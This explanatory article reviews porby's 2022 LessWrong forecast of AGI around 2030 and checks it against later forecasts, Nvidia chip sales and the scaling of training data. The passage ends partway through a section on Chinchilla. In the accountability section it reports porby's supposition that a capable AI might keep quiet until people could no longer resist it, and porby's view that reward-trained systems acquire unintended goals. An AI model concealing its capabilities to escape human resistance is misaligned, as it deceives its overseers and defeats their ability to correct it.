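# porby's AI timeline forecast of 2022 and how it compares with later developments

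## What did porby predict, and have the estimates changed?

*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* is an essay that the pseudonymous writer porby published on 28 September 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a main subject. porby gave a median date of about 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and explained why their estimate had moved much earlier. They wrote the essay for the AI Worldview Prize, a contest in which the Future Fund offered money for arguments that would shift its own probabilities about AI. The Future Fund was a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

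ChatGPT was then two months away, and GPT-4 about half a year. The best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and porby's case rested largely on it and related models. Engineers had got a great deal of what people call intelligence out of these systems with what porby considered far too little effort, and more looked achievable with little extra work. The models managed this even though they do only a bounded amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produce. Meanwhile, companies were buying nearly all the suitable chips that manufacturers could make.

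Porby used "AGI" to mean AI capable enough to be a genuine threat to humanity's future or survival if people misuse it or if it is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what its makers intended. This definition concerns only capability, so an AI could meet it without having harmed anyone. It also needn't be conscious, because porby defined intelligence as the complex problem-solving that helps achieve goals. They thought their definition of AGI was slightly stricter than the Future Fund's, but expected AI to meet both at nearly the same time.

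Unless porby noted otherwise, every prediction in the essay was also conditional on the world staying "at least remotely normal." A nuclear war that wrecked the chip factories would void the forecast rather than count against it. Conditions like this can become excuses for failed forecasts, but nothing from 2022 to 2026 comes close to triggering this one.

### The median and the chart

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A careful timeline spreads probability across the possible dates, perhaps leaving some for "never". The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, so a median of 2030 means that porby thought AGI by 2030 was about as likely as not. If there is still no AGI when 2031 comes, that won't prove the forecast wrong.

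Two forecasters could both have a median of 2030 even if one thought AGI 90% likely by 2040 and the other 60% likely. The difference would show only in the whole distribution, which porby drew as a chart of "timeline densities" (how much probability falls around each date). The text around the chart gives no figure for 2040. The closest substitute is porby's remark that a world without very strong AI by 2043 would feel like a "plot hole", which suggests a high probability by then.

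porby had one doubt about the chart while proofreading: perhaps the share for 2035 should have been higher, at the expense of the long tail of later dates. This would have left the median alone, since both the points taken away and the points added lie after 2030. It would have raised the probability of AGI by 2035 or 2040. If porby's stated doubt points anywhere, then, it points to a forecast somewhat more confident about the 2030s than the one they published.

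A critical commenter called Sen read porby's chart as giving AGI less than a 5% chance of arriving before 2025. On that reading, the absence of AGI by 2025 is little evidence for or against the forecast. Suppose porby gave a 5% chance to AGI before 2025 and a 50% chance to AGI before 2030. Once 2025 arrives without AGI, 45 of the remaining 95 percentage points fall before 2030, so the chance of AGI by 2030 drops only from 50% to about 47%.

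porby called the numbers a snapshot of intuitions and didn't claim to have derived them rigorously. They had reasons for not using the more formal methods. One is to break a question into steps, put a probability on each and multiply. Six steps at 80% each come out at about 26%, and porby thought that stacking modest estimates in this way tends to push the answer down until it is useless. (They acknowledged that Joseph Carlsmith, who had used the method in a report on AI risk, knew of the problem and said so.) Another is to take the "outside view", which means starting from how often comparable things have happened in the past. porby found this reasonable for someone with nothing else to go on, but thought that the direct evidence about AI had become strong enough to override it. The drawback of working from intuition is that nobody can take porby's inputs and recompute 2030. Other people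 can only compare the result with what happens.

### How porby got to 2030

porby's estimate had moved a long way before 2022, and they treated the history as part of the argument.

| When | Occasion | porby's median for AGI | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | An early guess, as porby later recalled it | 2080 to 2090 | 72 to 82 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat a top professional | About 2050 | About 34 |
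| 2020 | GPT-3 came out | Roughly ten years off, if progress continued | About 10 |
| September 2022 | The essay | About 2030 | About 8 |

GPT-3 was the main reason porby's timeline shortened. porby was struck less by the quality of its text than by its design, which was essentially that of GPT-2, only much bigger. porby concluded in 2020 that their timeline would have to shrink to around ten years, or about 2030, if AI avoided another long slump and something like GPT-4 followed within a few years and showed further gains. The median in the 2022 essay was therefore hardly new. By September 2022 porby had seen enough progress to drop those conditions, even though GPT-4 itself hadn't appeared.

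porby drew from this history a consistency test for other people's forecasts. Suppose someone in 2022 has a median estimate of 2080. If recent progress surprised them, it should have pulled their estimate earlier, so their previous estimate must have been far later than 2080. If it didn't surprise them, they must have an unusually good model of the field, which they should be able to explain and use to predict the next few months and years. porby had never heard of anyone with such a model and asked anyone who had one to come forward. porby also doubted that everyone who expected a fifty-year wait in 2022 had once expected a much longer one. porby guessed that most people hadn't been tracking their probabilities, and had only started to think about the question after some startling result and settled on a number that didn't sound too crazy.

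The test is to undo the updates that led to a present belief. If the earlier belief this gives is too extreme for anyone to have held, something is wrong with the present one. porby's example of "too extreme" is a person who spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly from now until the end of the universe. This puts the chance of AGI in the next thousand years at about zero, though it sounds like modest uncertainty. Evidence that shortened the timeline by a factor of ten trillion would still leave that chance at about zero.

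This is a good exercise, but it proves less than porby wanted, because a result can surprise someone without giving them reason to expect AGI sooner. Someone astonished that GPT-3 could write fluent prose might have concluded that fluent prose is easier than they thought, and a worse sign of general intelligence. They could then consistently keep the same timeline. Whether that's a fair inference or an excuse depends on whether they can name in advance an achievement that would change their timeline, which is roughly what porby was asking for.

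porby's own record has two soft spots as well. The 2008 figure is a recollection. And a run of large revisions all in the same direction is a warning sign in any forecaster, because someone who can see the next revision coming should make it now. On that view the thing to watch after 2022 was whether the median kept sliding towards the present.

### The argument over accountability

In October 2022 Sen saved a copy of the essay in the Internet Archive and said so in the comments. If the prediction had not come true in 5 to 15 years, Sen wanted it on record as one of many serious claims that world-ending AI was close, so that the author could not explain it away. Sen called such predictions "ethical posturing" because the forecaster can always say that a false alarm was better than silence. Sen added that other people had received millions to work on such predictions, and that forecasters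 who turn out wrong should answer for any harm they have done to society.

porby had no quarrel with the archiving, and hoped that events would make them look silly. They did object to the idea of a debt. Nobody had paid them (though the Future Fund might later choose to), they had made no bet with society, and Sen's first comments offered no reward for being right to balance the penalty for being wrong. They would accept a loss of reputation for getting wrong something they should have known, and would pay up on any bet they lost. But they worried that Sen's principle came down to telling people not to speak in public in case they were mistaken, which, taken far enough, ends with the arrest of seismologists. They argued that writing down one's reasoning along with predictions is a service, because others can test it, and they wished that people with long timelines would do the same.

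Another commenter questioned Sen's ranking of forecasters. The commenter agreed that people whose predictions came true deserve the most trust, but said it isn't obvious that someone who predicted wrongly deserves less trust than someone who never predicted. Sen partly conceded, saying that the point was to keep a record and that forecasters who proved right would gain respect.

Sen was right to want a record, but "if the prediction does not come true" is hard to apply, because porby published a distribution and Sen's window runs from 2027 to 2037. No AGI by 2027 would be close to what porby expected, and under the forecast, no AGI by 2030 was about as likely as not. No AGI by 2037 would be considerably stronger evidence against the forecast. The clearest standard is 2043, because porby said that reaching that year without AGI would feel like a plot hole.

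It would also be hard to tell whether the forecast had come true. porby's definition depends on what an AI could do in bad hands or with bad aims, which nobody will test deliberately, and it includes no benchmark score or list of tasks. porby thought AGI might come with a kind of warning, perhaps a proof of concept whose implications only specialists would grasp. But they also allowed that a capable system might have a reason to keep quiet until people could no longer resist it, in which case the forecast could come true some time before anybody noticed.

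In 2023, after GPT-4 came out, one commenter asked whether to decide the matter in porby's favour or wait until the ambiguity about AGI had cleared up. Sen, porby's sharpest critic, answered that porby had defined AGI clearly and that no existing model met the definition. porby replied "Yup". GPT-4 was an easy case, though, and their agreement about it gives little help in judging a system that some experts already consider dangerous and others don't.

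### What moved in 2023 and what didn't

Porby's estimates had been moving earlier, but in the same reply, in April 2023, porby wrote that their timeline hadn't noticeably changed since the essay. GPT-4 was pretty much what they had expected, so by porby's own test there was no reason to revise the forecast. They also wrote that they would be surprised if GPT-5 turned out to be the end of humanity.

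The Future Fund had collapsed along with FTX in November 2022, and in 2023 another grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, ran a similar contest. porby substantially revised the essay for it, in a version updated as of 29 May 2023. The revision dealt only with timelines and left the estimate essentially unchanged. It improved the arguments and added a big new section, which porby redacted. In the original, porby had already withheld details about designs that would let models do more than a fixed amount of computation, out of concern about what readers might do with them. Withholding this material may have been prudent, but it is hard to reconcile with the defence porby had given Sen, because readers can't test the reasoning that was left out.

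In December 2023 porby again reported the same timeline, but their P(doom), the probability they gave to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, had come down to about 30%. The two numbers can move separately because P(doom) has two ingredients. For each possible date, take the probability that AGI arrives then, multiply it by the probability of catastrophe if it does, and add up the results:

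P(doom) = sum over dates of P(AGI arrives at that date) × P(doom if AGI arrives at that date)

In 2022 porby had charted both when AGI might arrive and how the risk of catastrophe depended on that date. They expected disaster if the architectures of the day somehow scaled up to AGI at once, and thought humanity would probably be fine if AGI took a hundred years. If AGI were guaranteed to be exactly fifty years away, they might have put the risk slightly below 15%, the Future Fund's estimate for a catastrophe through loss of control if AGI came by 2070. The risk fell with time because researchers would have longer to work on safety, but porby warned that it would hardly fall at all without serious effort. They gave the combined result only as a chart, with the comment "Not great", so the text has no starting figure to compare with the later 30%. They were worried enough to start working on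 the problem themselves, at least part time.

In 2023, porby's own research into how language models acquire their abilities changed the second ingredient. In the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the training process corrects it at every token. porby argued that such dense correction leaves little room for the model to develop aims of its own. It can produce a very capable system with no preferences about the state of the outside world, a property porby called goal agnosticism. People can then direct that capability, which porby saw as a real starting point for giving an AI the goals its makers want. porby therefore thought a catastrophe in which an AI turns on humanity of its own accord was much less likely than they had in mid-2022. The argument doesn't concern how soon AI will become capable, so it gave porby no reason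 to change the timeline.

porby put limits on this optimism. The argument applies to training by prediction. Where a system instead learns from rare and distant rewards, under very strong pressure and in a complex setting, porby agreed that it would almost certainly end up with goals other than the intended ones. They also said that a change in the dominant methods could undo the good news.

A commenter liked the theory but worried that if turning a goalless model into a goal-driven one is easy and brings wealth or power, somebody will do it, and that terrorists could use even the goalless version to design weapons. porby expected people to build goal-driven systems from goalless models and didn't think anyone should try to prevent it, since goalless models were meant to be a foundation for stronger systems. porby saw no great reward for developers in the more dangerous designs, but largely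 agreed with the commenter about weapons. Misuse, broadly defined, made up about 80% of porby's P(doom), and porby thought it much harder to control than nuclear or biological weapons, though not impossible.

Applied to the 30%, that share gives roughly 24 percentage points for misuse and 6 for everything else. These are loose numbers from comment threads, but they show how far porby's worry had shifted from what an AI might want to how people might misuse it.

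The last timeline porby is known to have endorsed is the one from December 2023. No comment giving a new date has turned up from 2024, 2025 or 2026. In February 2026, porby's LessWrong profile still displayed *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, which gives a median of about 2030 in its opening line. That is weak evidence of porby's current view, because a profile can keep showing an old post after its author stops agreeing with it.

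## How did the forecast compare with others, then and now?

In 2022, porby's median of 2030 was early, though not the earliest published. Some well-known forecasts clustered around 2040, and the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers was 2059. The fund offering the prize porby was competing for gave AGI a 20% chance by 2043.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, collected many of these forecasts and fitted curves to estimate figures the forecasters hadn't stated. The Future Fund's numbers come from Nick Beckstead, who announced its prize and called them personal estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts argued in teams for four months. Hadshar and the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported the results in *What do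 XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, had a shorter timeline than porby's. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the history of Kokotajlo's timeline.

| Forecaster | Date | What they forecast | Median | By 2030 | By about 2040, or the nearest date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
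| Metaculus users | 31 October 2022 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a short list of tests | 2028 | Over 50% | Not given |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2022; December 2022 | AGI | 2029; then 2027 | Over 50% | Not given |
| porby | 28 September 2022 | AI capable enough to threaten humanity | About 2030 | About 50% | Not given, but high |
| Metaculus users | 11 October 2022 | "Artificial general intelligence": a harder list, including robotics | 2039 | 29% | About 50% |
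| Ajeya Cotra | August 2022 | AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | About 2040 | 15% | About 50% |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2059 | 12% | 40% by 2050 |
| XPT superforecasters | 31 October 2022 | One system passes four tests | 2060 | Under 5% | About 5% by 2035 |
| XPT superforecasters | 31 October 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Between 2050 and 2100 | 1% | 21% by 2050 |
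| Future Fund | September 2022 | Cheap AI can replace all human labour, or changes the world as much | About 2080 (implied) | About 8% (implied) | 20% by 2043 |

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, was therefore on both sides of porby, depending on the list of tests.

Beckstead described the Future Fund's forecast as a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, with the yearly chance at the start about twice that at the end. That implies roughly one percentage point a year in the 2020s, compared with about six for porby. Beckstead couldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years, but had seen no argument for it good enough to justify a big change to the forecast. The fund offered $500,000 for work that raised its probability of AGI by 2043 to 45%, and $1.5 million for work that raised it above 75%. Accepting porby's median would have meant raising that probability above 45%.

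Forecasters with good records also disagreed. Samotsvety, a team with strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, while the XPT superforecasters gave 1% on their Bostrom question. The definitions differ, and Samotsvety's forecast dates from January 2023, after ChatGPT came out, but these differences are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap.

### How much of the gap is definition?

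The easier Metaculus question should give an earlier date than porby's forecast. In a discussion of *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), the commenter RyanCarey warned that the question's four tasks were already almost solved, and that a system could do all four without being able to automate all human work. Such a system would not necessarily be a threat.

It's less clear how the harder Metaculus question compares with porby's forecast. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must get through a conversation with someone trying to expose it as a machine, show wide expertise, and have robotic skills good enough to, for example, assemble a car from instructions. The robotics requirement pushes the date later than porby's, because an AI can be dangerous without robotic skills. But none of the requirements takes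 days or weeks of sustained work, which pulls the date earlier. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, pointed out that both Metaculus questions are about when such a system becomes publicly known, and it could exist before then. This builds in a delay that porby's forecast doesn't have, since porby's AGI could arrive in secret.

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, used a stricter definition than porby, requiring AI to be able to do "every task". An AI that could design a pandemic virus but was very bad at plumbing would count as AGI for porby but fall well short of that standard. Cotra's definition also pushes the date later, because a capable system counts only after it has had time to change the world. The Bostrom question adds a delay too, because Bostrom has to be convinced first.

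The Future Fund's definition looks as demanding as the survey's, since it requires that, for any job a human can do, some program can do it for $25 an hour or less. But the fund would also accept any AI that transformed the world to a similar degree, and would automatically count human extinction. Since porby expected AI to meet both definitions at nearly the same time, the wording can't explain why porby's forecast was so far from the fund's. The wording also can't explain Kokotajlo's earlier date, because the AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is probably a higher bar than porby's.

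Wording mattered a great deal inside the XPT. The superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, which used the Future Fund's definition, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, a lower probability for a date twenty years later. More of them answered the survey (78, against about 30), and it offered no reward for accuracy, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. Still, a forecast that changes this much with the phrasing can't be compared precisely with porby's.

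### The outside view and the MATH surprise

porby's dispute with the slower forecasters was largely about what should count as evidence. The purest outside-view estimate of the time came from Tom Davidson, whose work Beckstead drew on. In its simplest form the method treats each year since the field began in 1956 as an attempt to build AGI that failed. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *n* failures in a row, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(*n* + 2). With 66 failures by 2022, that gives about 1.5% for the next year and about 11% for the next eight. The rule assumes a one-in-two chance of success in the very first year, which is absurdly high for 1956, and Davidson's more careful version came out at about 8% by 2036.

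One can see why porby was unimpressed. In the yearly version, 2020 is one more failure, the same as 1975, even though GPT-3 came out in 2020. (Davidson also tried counting attempts by research effort, which gives recent years more weight, but still ignores what the research produced.)

porby wanted to rely instead on evidence such as the state of the field. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* argued that machine learning didn't look like a field running out of easy discoveries, because hunches regularly turned into record results and newcomers made real contributions within months. Progress didn't depend on one design either. A quite different kind of network had apparently matched transformers (the design behind GPT-3) at similar sizes, so porby expected other lines of research to replace any that failed.

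porby also turned a favourite tool of the slower forecasters around. Cotra's original model, from 2020, estimated the computation needed for AGI by comparison with biology, from a single human lifetime up to the whole of evolution, and had a median of about 2052. porby read such comparisons as upper bounds. Humans were the first general intelligence on the planet, which is no reason to think them the most efficient one possible. If even an absurdly cautious bound, such as all the computation that life has ever performed, looks reachable within a century, porby thought people should be alarmed. That is a good argument against "never" and against 2200. It does much less for 2030, because an upper bound on the difficulty leaves room for every date below it.

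In 2021, participants in a forecasting market predicted the best score any AI would have by the middle of 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems. Their central estimate was about 13%, but Google's language model Minerva scored about 50%. porby took this as a sign that people who thought they were being sensible about AI were badly underestimating it.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, was one of the people who mispredicted progress on MATH, and said so in July 2022. That surprise, which porby took as support for 2030, then moved Lifland's median for AGI from about 2060 to about 2050.

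Lifland's smaller step is defensible. A surprising result should shorten a timeline only to the extent that it was more likely if AGI is near than if it is far off. Someone who gives short timelines a 20% chance should go up to 33% if the MATH result was twice as likely under short timelines as under long ones. If it was equally likely under both, because competition problems turned out to need less general intelligence than people had assumed, they should stay at 20%. The market's error shows that forecasters misjudged MATH, but how much it shows about AGI depends on how much of AGI is like MATH, and nobody had a good measure of that. The same forecasting contest also included a benchmark for image classifiers' resistance to deliberately misleading pictures, where progress was slower than forecasters expected.

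Forecasters' predictions about their own future views are better evidence for porby, because they concern AGI itself. In July 2020, Metaculus users began predicting what date for AGI top forecasters would give two years later. Their combined guess was May 2035, and the answer turned out to be June 2030, about five years earlier. It probably matched porby's date only because of how the question defined AGI, since the median for the harder list was still around 2040 that autumn. Metaculus forecasts had also moved both ways before. By one commenter's account, the median for the question that RyanCarey was discussing went from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, then fell again.

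People still disagree about how seriously to take the superforecasters. On the forum page for *The case for AGI by 2030*, one writer calls their forecast pretty weak evidence because their predictions about computing power were very wrong, they don't seem to know much about AI, and organisers had picked them for skill at near-term political questions. Open Philanthropy expected AI to matter a great deal and soon, but it called the XPT results the best recent challenge to its worldview and awarded them $75,000, alongside the contest for which porby revised the essay.

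### Where the forecasts stand now

| Forecast | Median in 2022 | In between | Latest | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, harder list | 2039 to 2040 (October) | About 2033 (March 2023); 2031 (December 2024); June 2033 (October 2025) | September 2032 (March 2026) | Yes |
| Metaculus, easier list | 2028 (October) | About 2025 (March 2023) | October 2027 (October 2025) | Yes |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2059 | | 2047 (2023) | Yes |
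| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2164 | | 2116 (2023) | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | 2029; then 2027 | 2028 (February 2025) | December 2030 (January 2026) | Roughly |
| Lifland | 2050 (July) | 2038 (January 2024); 2031 (April 2025) | January 2035 (January 2026) | Roughly |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2060 | | 2047 (spring 2026) | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2046 | | 2050 (spring 2026) | No |

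Among forecasters' predictions, those on the harder Metaculus question have come closest to supporting porby's position. The median fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 in roughly the year around the essay, by The Decoder's figures, and has changed little since. It was June 2033 in late October 2025 on the page for Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), and September 2032 in the copy dated 15 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. porby had reached about the same forecast before the crowd did. The crowd is also far from sure, as the middle half of its distribution ran from late 2028 to mid-2045 in October 2025.

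In March 2023, the forecast for the easier question put the event a little over two years away. In October 2025, the forecast was still two years away, which is a reason not to read too much into any of these comparisons.

AI Impacts' "every task" date came forward by about twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a large shift for one year, but it was still much later than porby's. The researchers' answers are also hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's difficult to see which occupation would take another 69 years to automate. The same writer on the page for *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that the researchers weren't thinking very carefully about the question about occupations. Another suggestion there is that they had in mind jobs where customers want a human, but AI Impacts had told them to consider what would be feasible,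 whether or not anyone adopted it. The researchers also gave a 25% chance of AI that beats humans at all tasks by 2032, so a substantial minority view among them wasn't far from porby's.

Kokotajlo's median was initially earlier than porby's, then moved later to the same date. It stayed at 2027 for about two years, then slipped as progress ran somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. Lifland's median moved earlier, to 2031, and then back to 2035, partly because the group corrected its model. Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly, but it also clarified that they now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would delay the real date without making the forecasts wrong. porby's forecast assumed only that the world would stay remotely normal, which is a much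 weaker condition. Kokotajlo's forecasts also refer to several different milestones, including a "point of no return" and the automation of 99% of remote jobs, so small changes between them don't mean much.

These forecasts aren't independent evidence for 2030, because forecasters watch the same model releases and read each other's forecasts. XPT teams, for example, cited Cotra's update and Metaculus among their reasons for expecting AGI sooner.

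The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel is the clearest holdout. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Both dates assume that this happens this century, so they are earlier than they would be if they accounted for the chance that it happens later or never. But requiring AI to succeed in every occupation makes the dates later, since a single occupation can delay them, and an AI could be dangerous in porby's sense long before it was a better judge or therapist than nearly all humans in those jobs. That probably explains some of the nearly twenty-year gap between this panel and porby, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it. The difference between these dates and the 2022 ones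 doesn't show a trend, because the earlier question was about four tests.

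## Were the predictions about hardware and data right?

Hardware was central to porby's argument because computing power can make up for poor software. porby was more than 90% sure that the chips of 2022 were already good enough for AGI, given the right software. With far more of those chips, even an inefficient algorithm might be enough, and inefficient algorithms are easier to find than efficient ones.

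porby also treated chip sales as evidence about timelines. If valuable AI needs no fundamental breakthrough, companies have every reason to buy chips as fast as they can, so a buying spree is more likely in a world where AGI is near. It isn't proof, because demand might level off once buyers have what the current market needs. But a sustained slowdown across all makers of AI chips would have been some evidence against very short timelines.

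The 90% claim is almost impossible to refute. If someone builds AGI on chips from 2027, porby can still say that chips from 2022 would have been enough with better software. The claims about sales and computing power are easier to check.

### Nvidia's sales

porby measured computing power in "GPT3s". OpenAI needed about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3, and an A100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2022, can do about 1.56 × 10¹⁴ a second. One A100 would therefore take about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, or 761 months. Since chips rarely run at full speed, porby rounded this to a thousand A100s for about a month, and called a thousand A100s one GPT3.

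Nvidia's data center revenue was $3.806 billion in the quarter to July 2022. At $12,500 a chip, that is about 304,000 A100s, or about 3,300 a day, so Nvidia was making a little over three GPT3s a day. This estimate is very rough, as porby acknowledged. Some of the revenue came from networking equipment and other chips.

That revenue was 5.8 times what it had been three years earlier, and porby expected the trend to continue for the foreseeable future. The last column below projects revenue at the same growth rate.

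| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data center revenue | Multiple of July 2022 | Revenue if the earlier trend had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | $3.8 billion | 1 | |
| April 2023 | $4.3 billion | 1.1 | $5.9 billion |
| October 2023 | $14.5 billion | 3.8 | $7.9 billion |
| July 2025 | About $41 billion | 11 | $22 billion |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 28 | $46 billion |

The revenue forecasts were wrong at first. In October 2022, days after the essay came out, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In May 2023 porby called the revenue forecasts probably the essay's largest miss, because the forecasts hadn't accounted for the restrictions, and was unsure what this meant for timelines. About two weeks later Nvidia reported a record quarter, and porby conceded that the recovery had already happened by the time of the correction. Revenue of $4.3 billion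 was still well short of the trend, but the shortfall was brief. In a later comment on *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, porby pointed out that revenue more than tripled over the next two quarters.

The restrictions have made little difference to the total since then. Nvidia excluded data center computing sales to China from its outlook for the October 2026 quarter, but in November it reported that data center revenue for the quarter was 110% higher than a year earlier.

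porby also sketched a scenario for 2025, in which Nvidia would make five times as many chips. Each would be about four times as powerful as an A100, since the H100 would double its performance and the H100's successor would double it again. Nvidia would then be producing 20 times as much computing power. A thousand GPT3s, which took about ten months to make in 2022, would take about two weeks.

The fivefold increase in porby's scenario was much too low as a forecast of Nvidia's data center revenue, but it may have been too high as a forecast of the number of chips sold. Fortune (2026) put data center revenue for the quarter to July 2026 at $89.0 billion, up 117% in a year. That implies about $41 billion for the quarter to July 2025, which is 11 times the 2022 figure. The number of chips rose by less because the newer ones cost much more. If the average price had doubled to $25,000, Nvidia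 would have sold a little over five times as many chips, and if it had tripled, fewer than four times as many.

Computing power would have risen 20 times if each dollar bought almost twice as much of it as in 2022, which seems likely. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026. That is about 48,000 GPT3s, if one H100 counts as 3.2 A100s. Nvidia would have needed nearly 40 years to produce that much capacity at its 2022 pace, but only two years at 20 times that pace. Nvidia didn't make all of the chips, but most of the capacity dates from 2023 or later, so the twentyfold figure looks about right.

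The slowdown that would have counted against short timelines hasn't come. Nvidia's sales in the latest quarter were its highest yet, and it expects the next quarter's to be higher still. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that the US securities regulator is investigating the company's accounting, but it would take an extraordinary misstatement to turn a 28-fold rise into a slump. Companies would also buy chips at this rate if AI that falls well short of AGI were very profitable, so the boom is weaker evidence for porby's timeline than a slump would have been against it.

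### What each hyperscaler owns

porby expected each hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centers, such as Google or Microsoft) to have between 10,000 and 200,000 GPT3s within five years, which means by late September 2027. That is 10 million to 200 million A100s.

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips, but it counts them in H100s, so the comparison depends on how many A100s one H100 is worth. It converts between chips using their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI. By that measure, an H100 is worth about 3.2 A100s, since it is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second and an A100 at 624 trillion. porby's essay contains other ratios that could be used instead.

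| Basis for the conversion | A100s per H100 | 10,000 GPT3s in H100s | 200,000 GPT3s in H100s | Average hyperscaler at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| porby's cautious assumption | 2 | 5 million | 100 million | 4,300 GPT3s |
| 32-bit speeds in porby's essay | 2.4 | 4.1 million | 83 million | 5,200 GPT3s |
| 8-bit speeds, as Epoch uses | 3.2 | 3.2 million | 63 million | 6,800 GPT3s |
| Nvidia's figure for training a model like GPT-3 | 4 | 2.5 million | 50 million | 8,500 GPT3s |

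The last column is a rough average. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Taking 71% of 15 million H100s and dividing by five gives about 2.1 million each. The true average was probably higher, since the world total was above 15 million. The companies' shares also differ, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google first.

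At the end of 2025, with 21 months to go, the average hyperscaler was somewhat below porby's range on any of these conversions. If holdings double every year, which is roughly how fast Nvidia's sales have been growing, the average passes 10,000 GPT3s around the middle of 2026 on Epoch's conversion and reaches about 23,000 by the deadline. A company with half the average would only just reach the range by then. The forecast will probably come true, but porby said "each hyperscaler", so it would fail if the smallest of the five fell short.

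The top of the range is out of reach, because five companies with 200,000 GPT3s each would own more than 20 times the world's total at the start of 2026. It was unlikely even on porby's own assumptions, since Nvidia would make about 24,000 GPT3s a year for all its customers at the pace in the 2025 scenario. Porby also deserves less credit for being right with a range this wide, whose top is 20 times its bottom, than with a narrow one.

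Chip ownership doesn't show how much computing power is available for one enormous training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Anthropic rents mostly from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Much of this capacity also goes to answering users' requests.

### The predictions for 2043

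porby gave more than 90% to the hyperscalers having at least a million GPT3s by 2043, the equivalent of a billion A100s. It isn't clear whether this meant each of them or all of them together. Together, the five had about 34,000 at the end of 2025, so they need about five more doublings in 17 years. If porby meant each company, they need about seven.

porby also gave 70% to chips becoming at least 100 times as energy-efficient at machine learning by 2043. This started from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information on an ordinary computer. An H100 uses 350 joules a second, and porby calculated that the theoretical minimum for the same work was about 0.16 thousandths of a joule, roughly two million times less. Efficiency had been doubling about every 2.6 years, so there was room for about 50 more years of this before chips hit the limit. A hundredfold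 gain by 2043 needs one doubling every three years, which allows for some slowing.

jacob_cannell, a commenter, called this analysis naive. Chips now spend most of their energy moving bits around rather than doing logic with them, and people in the industry think that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is finally nearing its end. porby replied that they had left a lot out because they didn't think it would change the conclusion, and that the two of them seemed to agree about the parts of hardware that matter.

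porby was right about that as far as 2030 goes, since a forecaster who thinks the chips of 2022 are good enough doesn't need a hundredfold improvement. But the criticism matters for 2043. The Decoder's report put the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. At the same efficiency, a million GPT3s would need more than 200 gigawatts. Since 2022, companies have got much of their extra computing power by spending more money, and they can't keep multiplying their budgets by 28 every four years.

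It is too early to judge either prediction, and the one about efficiency will be hard to judge even in 2043. Newer chips are more efficient partly because they use less precise arithmetic, and porby didn't say whether switching from 32-bit to 8-bit operations should count as an improvement.

### Would the data run out?

More chips help only if there is something to train on. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a result, named after their model Chinchilla, which implied that data would become scarce much sooner than people had assumed. The computation needed to train a transformer is roughly

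C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Developers had mostly spent extra computing power on raising N. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind found that for a given C it is better to raise N and D together, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same amount of computation.

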